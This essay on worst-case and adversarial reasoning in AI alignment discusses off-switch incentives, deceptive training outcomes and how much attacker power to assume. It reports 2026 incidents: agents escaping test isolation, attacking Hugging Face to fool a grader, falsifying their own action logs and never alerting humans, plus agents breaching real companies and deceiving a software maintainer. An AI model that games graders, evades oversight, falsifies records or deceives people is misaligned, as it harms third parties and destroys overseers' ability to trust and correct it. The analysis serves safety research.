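The same approach is familiar in ordinary computing, where it takes little effort. For example, a computer has to check passwords without letting an intruder learn them. Yudkowsky wrote the fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In it, a philanthropist suggests encrypting the password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. A security professional objects that the computer could still reconstruct every password, so an intruder might trick it into doing so.

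Hiding more keys helps less than it appears to. If an intruder had a one-in-ten chance of finding each of seven keys, and the chances were independent, she would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But if she can read the disk directly, she can probably read all seven. If there is a one-in-ten chance that she can read the disk, seven keys are hardly safer than one.

The professional would instead store a one-way hash of each password, which nobody can practically turn back into the password. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who copies the whole file still has nothing that the computer will accept. The designer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the file, though she should still protect it in case the hash has a hidden weakness.

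Yudkowsky then leaves the dialogue to describe a conversation about AI. He had been discussing how to measure an AI's rate of improvement, so that an overnight breakthrough wouldn't leave it running unsupervised for hours. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess the speed, because the code should be harmless at any speed. This is the clearest reply to the charge of omnipotence, since his argument didn't depend on rapid improvement being probable and so couldn't be refuted by showing that it was improbable.

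He departs from cryptographers, who try to build something that will defeat a very strong opponent. *AI safety mindset* distinguishes security against a little brother, against major governments and against superintelligences, and calls the last unobtainable. It also makes the factual claim, which needs evidence, that any AI far beyond human ability could very probably manipulate the people who read what it writes. It therefore advises against having a superintelligent opponent at all.

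Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this advice into the design rule that the people running an AI and the AI itself should never come into conflict. (Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment.) If an AI has an off-switch, the designer should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than how to stop it from reaching the switch. Otherwise, the designer is running a search for ways around the safeguards and hoping it fails, which would be a foolish use of a computer even if the search found nothing.

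The method still includes barriers. Nuclear power stations have concrete containment shells, although no operator plans to let the core melt and rely on the shell. Similarly, in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky treats cutting an AI off from the internet as a backstop. He wants designers to begin as if no such barrier existed, so that it doesn't distract them from making an AI that would not want to hurt anyone.

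The omnipotence test applies only to that primary defence. For the backstops, Yudkowsky uses realistic estimates of an AI's abilities, and he calls making such estimates a reasonable project. He suggests putting the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and making sure there are no phone masts nearby. An omnipotent AI would get past both, so the cage is worth building only if the AI has realistic amounts of power and can't break what people believe to be the laws of physics. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people who assume unlimited power have no reason to limit it. Yudkowsky does have a reason, but he ranks limits second and they would put them first.

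Nobody has yet found the equivalent of the password hash for AI. *Non-adversarial principle* calls implementing the principle a major open problem and uses a shutdown button to show why. An AI told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so by default it has a reason to keep running. If designers make it want the button to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want to obey the operators' wishes about the button, it gains a reason to influence those wishes. If they make it want to shut down when someone presses the button, it may first build a second AI to fetch the coffee. They could try to build an AI that never thinks about the button, but the most accurate model of its world will include the button.

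### Reasons to expect the worst

People assume the worst about AI for different reasons, and Yudkowsky's answer to "that's unlikely" fits only some of those reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris lists six, and for five of them he explains how someone relying on that reason should respond when a critic calls the scenario far-fetched. Mary Phuong's two questions divide the list into three reasons for believing that things will go badly and three for working on cases in which they do.

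One reason to expect a far-fetched harmful action is that something is searching for a way to hurt you. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden catches, it will probably find a catch that they miss. Shlegeris would agree with a critic that the harmful action is strange compared with most possible actions, but he would still expect it because a powerful search is selecting for actions like it. The critic then has to show that there is no such search, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find. Shlegeris's claim is a factual one about what a misaligned AI would do if someone built it, and it leaves open how likely that is.

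*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* gives an example of how a deliberate search can find failures that random testing would miss. A program that accepts a kilobyte of data has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. That is only one input in 10²³⁰⁰, so a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. For this reason, Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that it would not be reassuring if only a few of an AI's possible actions were disastrous.

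They agree less about the AI's abilities. Shlegeris gives less weight to the possibility that an AI becomes capable enough during training to escape an isolated computer by exploiting unknown physics. He thinks a dangerous AI would more likely wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, since that is how they make money from it.

Things can also go badly without any search for harm, because most of the possible results are bad. Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its score. Evan Hubinger and colleagues have argued that there are more ways for training to produce a model that only pretends to be aligned than one that is robustly aligned. On this argument, SGD doesn't search for bad models, so if half the models it might find were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting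 an aligned one. Somebody who holds this view should deny the critic's claim that the scenario is far-fetched, and then argue about how common the bad models are.

Shlegeris had been confusing these two reasons, and the difference between them affects how much a safety measure helps. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and developers find a method that rules out 90 of the dangerous ones. The chance of a dangerous result falls from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose a misaligned AI has 100 ways past its safeguards, and developers close 90 of them. The AI needs only one of the remaining ten and is looking for them, so the danger may hardly fall. A researcher who treats SGD as an opponent will wrongly dismiss the training method as nearly worthless because some dangerous models survive it, while one who treats the AI like SGD will greatly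 overestimate the safety gained by closing the 90 gaps.

Ryan Greenblatt contributed the remaining reason for belief, the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. Shlegeris doesn't answer the critic here, but the natural answer would be to cite the record of similar projects. That record could justify a gloomier forecast than the planners' own, but hardly an expectation of the worst possible outcome, because most projects that overrun don't end in disaster.

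### Reasons to work on the worst

Shlegeris's cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. He agrees that this is usually unrealistically pessimistic, but a method that works against this eavesdropper will also work against weaker ones. If he can't find such a method, he will at least have learned that people need some other way to keep their messages from being read. Alignment researchers sometimes reason like this when they assume that they will have no tools for understanding what happens inside a neural network. They may well expect to have such tools, but want a method that doesn't rely on them.

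This allows the answer that the scenario is surprisingly bad but worth solving, because the solution will probably work whatever the facts turn out to be. That answer comes closest to what Yudkowsky says about the speed of an AI's improvement, and it is the only reason on the list that is a design assumption in the cryptographer's sense. Shlegeris adds the condition that nobody has yet convinced him the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible. If somebody does, he has to weaken the assumption or look for another approach. The assumption is justified by the solution it helps researchers find, and they can't find one if they assume an opponent that no design could survive.

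Another reason for working on bad cases is that effort may do more good there. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success depends on x, the amount by which progress on alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem, according to a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. A little extra progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when the odds are even as when success or failure is almost certain.

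Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is harder, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. Her overall probability of catastrophe is about 6%. A unit of progress that helps only in the harder case is worth about 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, while one that helps only in the easy case is worth about 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. She should work on the harder case because her work matters more there, even though she would agree with a critic who called that case unlikely.

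Unlike the cryptographer, she needs probabilities to reach this conclusion. If she lowered the chance of the harder case from 10% to 1%, work on it would be worth only 0.0025 and she should switch to the easy case. The argument can also favour optimistic assumptions. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the password dialogue, the security professional sees no point in advising a careless company whose odds of failure are a million to one. Polite advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which is still practically hopeless. The same improvement in the odds would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%. Shlegeris infers that people who think catastrophe more likely than not should work on cases that are better than they expect.

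He calls the last reason "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. His example is a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't think this very likely, but he thinks there are probably a hundred other scenarios about as plausible, and that some people should try to prevent them. If a hundred such dangers were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%. A researcher can guard against each danger without expecting it to happen, but her case for the whole programme includes a factual claim about how many dangers there are and how likely it is that at least one will happen.

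### Christiano's search for failure stories

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes what is probably the most deliberate use of worst-case assumptions in AI research. Christiano wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. He looked instead for training methods that would work however those facts turned out. *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* describes the same aim for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where he pursued this research.

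Christiano alternates between inventing a training method and inventing a plausible story about how it fails. In his simplest example, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each of its possible actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see, and uses that influence to make the cameras show a fake future that looks better than any real one.

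He thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He didn't need it to be likely. The story was consistent with everything he knew about the world, so he rejected the method and looked for another.

Christiano next considered giving the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed. This fails if the AI's model of the world is too complicated to divide into pieces that the assistants can check. Developers could refuse to use such a model, but they would fall behind competitors who used it. He counts that as failure too, because his standard, unlike the omnipotence test, requires methods to remain competitive.

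Christiano's stories can also turn out to be wrong. One possible remedy was to have the AI search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined this failing because the AI learned to simulate the world atom by atom, without any of the concepts people use. He rejected that story when he realised that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself, though a version with a simpler but still alien model survived. Yudkowsky's test would not require rejecting a story for contradicting known facts, because the omnipotent AI it imagines contradicts them by definition.

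Christiano compares his method with the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions. A cryptographer can state every move an attacker may make, and a computer scientist can specify exactly the network on which a program runs slowly, but nobody can describe a future world completely. Researchers using Christiano's method therefore have to judge whether a failure story is plausible. ARC acknowledges that its researchers may also miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic AI models. In exchange, they can reject many ideas on paper without building them.

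Some readers thought Christiano understated the danger by calling egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. One objected that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Christiano removed the phrase but defended the idea. He said that if opening a compressed file made his computer record everything he typed and send it to a stranger, he would call that a strange and extreme failure, and one that good code should always prevent, even if it happened by default without extensive precautions. He also did not think the objection implied that catastrophe was the default result of people's actual attempts to build useful AI. He said much of their disagreement came from his thinking it far more likely that developers could get by with improvised methods until early AI systems had changed the situation completely.

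So he rejected methods because of failure stories that he didn't necessarily expect to come true, and made his forecasts separately. Later in 2021, he guessed on the podcast AXRP that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He gave the research a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible failure story.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its current project, which is to explain mechanically why neural networks behave as they do and use the explanations to predict when they will misbehave. He presents the project as a backup in case existing methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of that at 20–30%. His reasoning is closer to the argument about where effort does most good than to the cryptographer's argument, because the case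 for a backup weakens if the chance of needing it is much smaller.

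## Whether an AI system counts as an adversary

Cryptographers can safely assume that someone wants to read the message. AI developers can be less sure that they face an adversary, because the potential adversary is the system they are building, and it may not try to get past their safeguards. If nothing is trying to get past them, developers can treat failures as random faults, and the comparison with cryptography is much weaker.

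### What a search changes

Suppose that at some point in its work an AI system could take any of 10,000 actions, and that one of them would be disastrous. If it picks an action at random on 100 occasions, the chance that it picks the disastrous one at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. If the system wants the disastrous action, can recognise it and has time to go through the whole list, it will almost certainly take it on the first occasion.

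An AI system can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. Suppose one of 10,000 possible actions would cause a disaster, and the system examines some of them at random and takes whichever would finish its task soonest. If the disastrous action is no faster than average, examining more actions doesn't add to the danger. But if it is the fastest, perhaps because it skips a safety check, the system will take it whenever it finds it. A system that examines 100 actions will find it about 1% of the time. One that examines 10,000 (some of them more than once) will find it about 63% of the time, and one that examines 50,000 will find it more than 99% of the time.

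An AI system that searches hard for something its safeguards block would be an adversary in the security engineer's sense, which doesn't require malice. Whether AI systems count as adversaries therefore depends partly on whether training produces systems that behave this way.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, argued in a 2023 response to an interview with Yudkowsky that intuitions from computer security don't carry over to machine learning. He said that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is stranger than most. Engineers can often swap parts of a neural network around and it will still work, which isn't true of a rocket.

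That is a reason to check the analogy, but it doesn't show where the analogy fails. Pope's better argument is that there is usually no adversary in training. If a filter blocks 99% of new attacks on a website, attackers will soon learn to use the other 1%, and the filter will block almost nothing. If a training technique produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time, it will still do so next year, because gradient descent doesn't look for ways around the technique. Pope therefore thought such a technique would be very close to a full solution.

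He accepted that users attack finished models with prompts designed to make them misbehave, but he pointed out that ChatGPT was not steering ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its own rules. He also did not think a model had to withstand every possible prompt. Enough pain or hunger could make any decent person act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. He expected an AI that did the same to be much easier to build than one that nothing could corrupt.

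He also remarked that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise a child. The comparison will persuade only readers who already share his view that AI training resembles the way people acquire their values, because others have no reason to expect advice for parents to work on a neural network.

Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but argued that it can't interfere with the work of people who haven't built it yet. He wanted them to avoid creating hostile AIs, and noted that Yudkowsky shared this goal but thought it much harder to achieve.

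### Pressure without an enemy

One reader replied that in AI the intelligence is inside the system, so a capable AI, unlike ordinary software, might think about its designer's precautions. Pope agreed that this was true of a finished, misaligned AI, and the reader agreed that training isn't trying to trick anybody. They still disagreed about how many combinations of training data and scoring rule lead to an aligned AI. The reader thought very few do, so developers need a security mindset to choose one. Pope was more hopeful, partly because language models with more general training were better at learning the intended rule from a few examples instead of a shortcut that happened to fit.

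Shlegeris distinguishes between training and the system it produces. On that distinction, training is not an opponent, even if the reader is right and failure is likely. The trained model might be one, because a misaligned model could behave well only while developers are testing it. Developers checking whether a trained model is safe would therefore need to think like security engineers, even if Pope is right about training.

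*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* makes the bolder claim that the pressure begins during training and needs no hostile party. It builds on Yudkowsky's remark that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. One of its examples is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. Some groups bred less, as one might expect, but others took longer to mature or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Wade had no opponent, but selecting for few adults favoured every way of keeping their number down.

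According to the essay, developers who train a system rely on assumptions about their data and about what the system will learn. This is true of all training, since nobody can check everything a network might learn. The essay then argues that a superintelligence learns better than people do, so if one of the assumptions is false, it may discover this, or something that follows from it, before the developers do. This also seems right, though it applies less to present systems. The essay adds that when an assumption is false in this way, the developers would prefer a less able learner, which puts them at odds with their own system.

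The last step needs more support. A commenter objected that an intelligent system might notice that an assumption was going to fail and do nothing, or tell people. If a model finds a flaw in its enclosure and reports it, its developers benefit from its ability. The reply was that the important assumptions are about the learner itself, for example that a system trained only to predict text won't learn to plan far ahead. Such an assumption can fail without the system exploiting anything, but whether greater ability makes the failure worse depends on what the system then plans to do.

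Another of the essay's examples partly fills the gap. Developers reward an AI for writing programs that perform well and penalise it for every security flaw they find. One day it writes a program with a flaw they can't detect, and they give it full marks. A flawless program that performed equally well would have earned the same marks, so training favours the hidden flaw only if it helps the program score better, perhaps by leaving out a slow check. The essay is therefore too quick to infer that the developers have taught the AI to write undetectable flaws. If the flaw does raise the score, each round of training strengthens the habit. Better inspection removes the flaws inspectors can find and leaves the others, much as a filter leaves the attacks it can't block.

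So the argument works if and only if training rewards a system for exploiting its developers' mistakes. Pope advised developers not to reward AIs for bad actions. His 99% technique would stay at 99% if they could follow that advice, but it could get worse as training went on if they sometimes rewarded bad actions without noticing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had to look into whether an AI system counts as an adversary. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 records of the agents’ actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI also published its own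 technical report.

OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

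Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given task if no model had ever solved it.

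Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. Before she saw the records, Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up their main message board they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

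The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, with the grader the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. This difference matters little to whether the agents were adversaries. On either account, they were trying to pass a test, and they searched for and used weaknesses in the barriers around them and in another company's systems because those stood in the way.

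The records don't suggest that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation contradicts the article's suggestion that the models didn't know they were hacking. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One continued on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would have meant manipulating a real person. But in all the records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

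Many agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, though the ones they found were small tests and easy to spot. In their reasoning, the agents discussed deceiving the grader and getting past automated security checks, but very rarely discussed deceiving people. OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Cotra, giving her own view, warned that this may be luck, because the same tricks alter the records that people read, and the agents could easily have used them against human investigators instead.

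### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records for earlier signs of this behaviour and found that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original and copied it, and the training process gave it a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so. It took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and OpenAI says that rewards in cases like this can reinforce such behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, the rate at which agents probed systems they were supposed to leave alone went up. (OpenAI charted only part of that run, so the increase over the whole run could look different.)

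This supports the narrower claim that rewards in training can create adversarial pressure. As Pope said, gradient descent was not trying to work against OpenAI. But OpenAI was rewarding some of its agents for getting around obstacles, and they did more of it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, which leaves mainly the ones it missed or hasn't managed to fix. Pope's advice is also hard to follow, because faults in the training environment make some tasks impossible to solve as intended, and an unexpected shortcut may be what a developer wants from a clever agent.

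The effect also appeared outside hacking tests. In May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files the agent couldn't open. It tried to break through to the internet to fetch them, but failed.

OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. That would nearly eliminate a problem caused by random faults, but it may help less when agents are searching for weaknesses and can share what they find. In July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, another posted a reproduction of it, and hundreds then joined the attack. If a hundredfold cut had reduced the 700 attackers to seven, Hugging Face's safety would have depended on how hard the first weakness was to find, because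 once one agent had found it, the other six could have used it.

### The limits of the July agents

The agents did serious damage to Hugging Face's security, running their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories. But they failed at much of what they tried. By July 13, where the investigation stopped, Wijk and colleagues had seen no agent succeed in erasing earlier entries from its record or replacing an impossible target with an easier one. The attack also produced little that would help fool the grader. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs, and the attack faded. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of them found that their access no longer worked and decided to wait.

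Ending its process would not have stopped an attacker with unlimited power. The agents also benefited from lax monitoring. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misusing the same internal service in late June and again on July 5, but the company restarted its cyber tests on July 7. It didn't detect the activity behind the break-in until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. How far these agents got is therefore limited evidence of how strong an attacker a designer should assume.

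The investigation's evidence about motives is also limited. The investigators could study the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents only through its records. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They had agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The lack of hostility in one week's records is therefore not a safe basis for predicting what the same models would do with a different task.

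### Two other sets of tests

After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It had intended the models to work in isolated environments with fictional targets but had set up a test wrongly. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and that three models were involved.

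These cases are weaker evidence that a model is an adversary. A model that attacks a real company because its developers led it to expect a fictional one is doing its assigned job on the wrong target, and a person in the same position might make the same mistake. The model's behavior after it sees signs that the target is real is more revealing. According to Paganini, the three models behaved differently at that point, which suggests that the answer depends on the AI system.

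The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar difference between models. In late July it ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges, and in ten of them agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual filters against misuse, took the other two. Scientific American adds that AISI tested seven models and that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in a single attempt. Mythos 5 must therefore account for the other nine attempts, and the remaining five models took no such actions.

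AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. In some runs, they sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems. AISI called one sequence by Mythos 5 the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The target, who maintained a software project, rejected the agent's code. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Simon Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, the attempts were unsuccessful and, to the best of AISI's knowledge, did no real-world harm. Taken with the July records, this suggests that agents that mostly ignore people may still try to deceive a person who is in the way of their goal.

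Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suits an agent that pursues its assigned task by means that nobody wanted. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of the July incident, and suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the security problem any smaller, because learning that an intruder wasn't hostile does little to help the owner of the system it broke into.

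This probably happens less often in everyday use than the public record suggests, because most of the agents in these cases were told to hack something, and some ran without their normal safeguards. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind the worst ones.

Cotra writes that the July attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover from the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers. In August 2026 she expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting foothold inside an AI company. The July records support her claim that agents can cooperate on a large scale against a defence, but they give much less support to her timetable, which assumes that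 abilities will keep improving very quickly and that behaviour will make another jump as large as the last one.

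## How much power to assume

A developer who treats an AI system as an adversary still has to decide how capable an adversary to plan for. Assuming that the system can do anything gives the developer no basis for choosing between defenses, because none would work. If a bank planned for thieves who could walk through steel, for example, a vault would protect its cash no better than a cardboard box. Security engineers therefore plan for attackers with limited abilities, and AI designers who borrow their method need to do the same or explain why they don't have to.

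Suppose the bank can choose among three doors, and attackers range in strength from 1 to 10. The cheapest door stops attackers up to strength 3, the next up to 6 and the best up to 9. If the designer plans for strength 5, the cheapest door fails and the other two pass. At strength 8, only the best one passes. At strength 10 they all fail, so the assumption gives no reason to prefer any of them. A designer who followed minimax would buy no door, because the bank would lose its cash either way but would save the price of the door.

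### Worst cases that nothing survives

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, raised this problem in the discussion that followed Shlegeris's list of reasons for assuming the worst. He expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. He was more hopeful about assumptions grounded in experiments, and thought many of them would stay true as AI became far more capable. Steinhardt, who had written his doctoral thesis on worst-case methods, didn't oppose them in general, but he thought they usually made a problem much harder and that researchers should be careful where they used them.

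Another participant had suggested that the worst case is the second-simplest assumption a researcher can make, after assuming that the problem never comes up. Steinhardt answered that there are many possible worst cases. Someone designing a spam filter, for example, could assume the worst about how spammers word their messages, about the people who labelled the filter's training examples, or both.

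Steinhardt cited the no-free-lunch theorem to explain why assuming the worst about everything usually makes machine learning impossible. Suppose a program has seen nine cards, each red or blue, and must predict the colour of the tenth. If the tenth could be either colour whatever the first nine were, any prediction could be wrong, so a sophisticated program has the same worst case as one that always predicts red. According to the theorem, every method of prediction is also right equally often on average over all possible colourings of the unseen cards. To prefer one program to another, a researcher has to assume that the cards follow some kind of pattern.

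One commenter replied that this depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but a learner can guarantee low regret, which measures its performance against the best advice it had:

regret = learner's mistakes − mistakes of the best adviser

Suppose ten advisers each predict rain or no rain every day for 1,000 days, and an adversary chooses the weather. A learner starts by trusting all ten equally and trusts an adviser less after each mistake that adviser makes. Each day it follows one adviser picked at random, with more trusted advisers more likely to be picked. By a standard result, if the learner adjusts its trust at the right rate, its expected regret (how many more mistakes it makes than the best adviser) is at most √(½ × 1,000 × ln 10), or about 34. This holds whatever weather the adversary chooses, but the learner will still do badly if all ten advisers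 do.

Even this guarantee assumes a limit on the adversary. She may know how the learner works and how much it trusts each adviser, but not which adviser it will pick today. If she knew that, she could make the learner wrong whenever the advisers disagreed. With one adviser who always said "rain" and another who always said "no rain", she could make it wrong on all 1,000 days. One of those advisers would have been right on at least 500 days, so the learner's regret would be at least 500.

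The same commenter hoped that a robot which doesn't deliberately murder its owner would be a similarly sensible goal in the worst case, but left open whether anyone could achieve it. That caution seems right, because an assumption that rules out one goal may leave a more modest one achievable, but somebody has to show that it does.

Another participant in the discussion argued that finding the best design for the worst case is often fairly easy, but finding an acceptable one is harder and, in machine learning, typically impossible. A compromise is to plan for a case that is worse than nearly all others but not the worst of all. Website operators do this when they measure how long the slowest 1% of visitors wait, instead of the average visitor or the slowest one ever. They can do it because they have records of millions of visits. Choosing a limit this way requires some evidence about what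 is likely, so a limited threat model may contain a little forecasting.

An impossible target can still be useful for research. Steinhardt expected Redwood Research to fail if it used the techniques then available to try to make a language model completely robust against an adversary. He thought defending against even a fairly restricted adversary would be impossible unless the model became less accurate on ordinary inputs. He still supported the project because he thought the researchers would learn interesting things by trying.

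### Testing what an AI aims at

In Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, a designer asks what an AI would do if nothing could stop it. Assuming unlimited power doesn't help her compare barriers, since every barrier would fail, but it can help her compare designs, because different designs can lead to different behavior. The delivery program that would clear everyone else off the roads fails the test, while a program that chooses only among kinds of plans its users have approved may pass.

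Asking whether a design would be safe with unlimited power helps a designer choose only if some available design passes that test. If every delivery program that anyone knows how to write would do something terrible with unlimited power, the test can't help her choose among them. Suppose one program would do harm as soon as it could control a single traffic light, and another only if it could control every road in the country. The second is surely the better one to run, but both fail the test.

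People who must choose among imperfect systems could rank them by how much power each would need before it did harm. That would be more informative than assuming that every system is superintelligent, but it would require an estimate of how much power a system might get, which Yudkowsky wanted designers to do without. They therefore need a more limited assumption, like the realistic estimates Yudkowsky himself uses for backstops.

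### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

American nuclear regulators have had to write down how powerful an attacker to assume. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat, the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, for privately run power stations and for sites that handle weapons-usable material.

The public version is in the federal regulations, which I cite from eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the online text as of July 2026. The attackers have military training, are willing to die, and know which equipment to hit. They can attack as one group through one entrance or as several groups and individuals through different ones. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they can use boats as well as land vehicles. An insider may give them information, disable alarms or join the fighting. The site must also be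 ready for an internal threat, a bomb in a vehicle or a boat, and a cyber attack.

The rule leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons to expect. The NRC keeps those details in restricted documents because publishing them would let real attackers know what they needed to exceed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced most of the present wording, explains how the agency chose the threat to assume. The agency did not intend to describe a worst case, because "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". Its staff considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for, and intelligence and law-enforcement agencies reviewed the results. To decide how many attackers to assume, the staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several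 years, including the few very large ones. They also looked at known attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals.

Some members of the public wanted sites to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number who carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC noted that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four teams. The same event suggests an attacking force of 19 or of about five, depending on the count, so choosing a number required judgement.

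The NRC also limits the assumed attack according to what the defenders can do, assuming the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to defend a site against. Guards generally have only the weapons that civilians can buy, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to specify an attacker that only military weapons could stop. It therefore left out attacks from the air, which would require anti-aircraft missiles. It added that guards might not have time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and that shooting it down could harm people nearby.

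This was the most contested decision. Of the 919 public comments on the draft, about 820 asked the NRC to consider barriers such as "beamhenges", screens of steel beams and cables around a plant that would break up an approaching aircraft. The NRC refused, relying on airport security and the armed forces to prevent an attack by aircraft. It had already ordered operators to prepare to keep the reactor cool after a large fire or explosion. Its engineers had studied a limited number of plants and found that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

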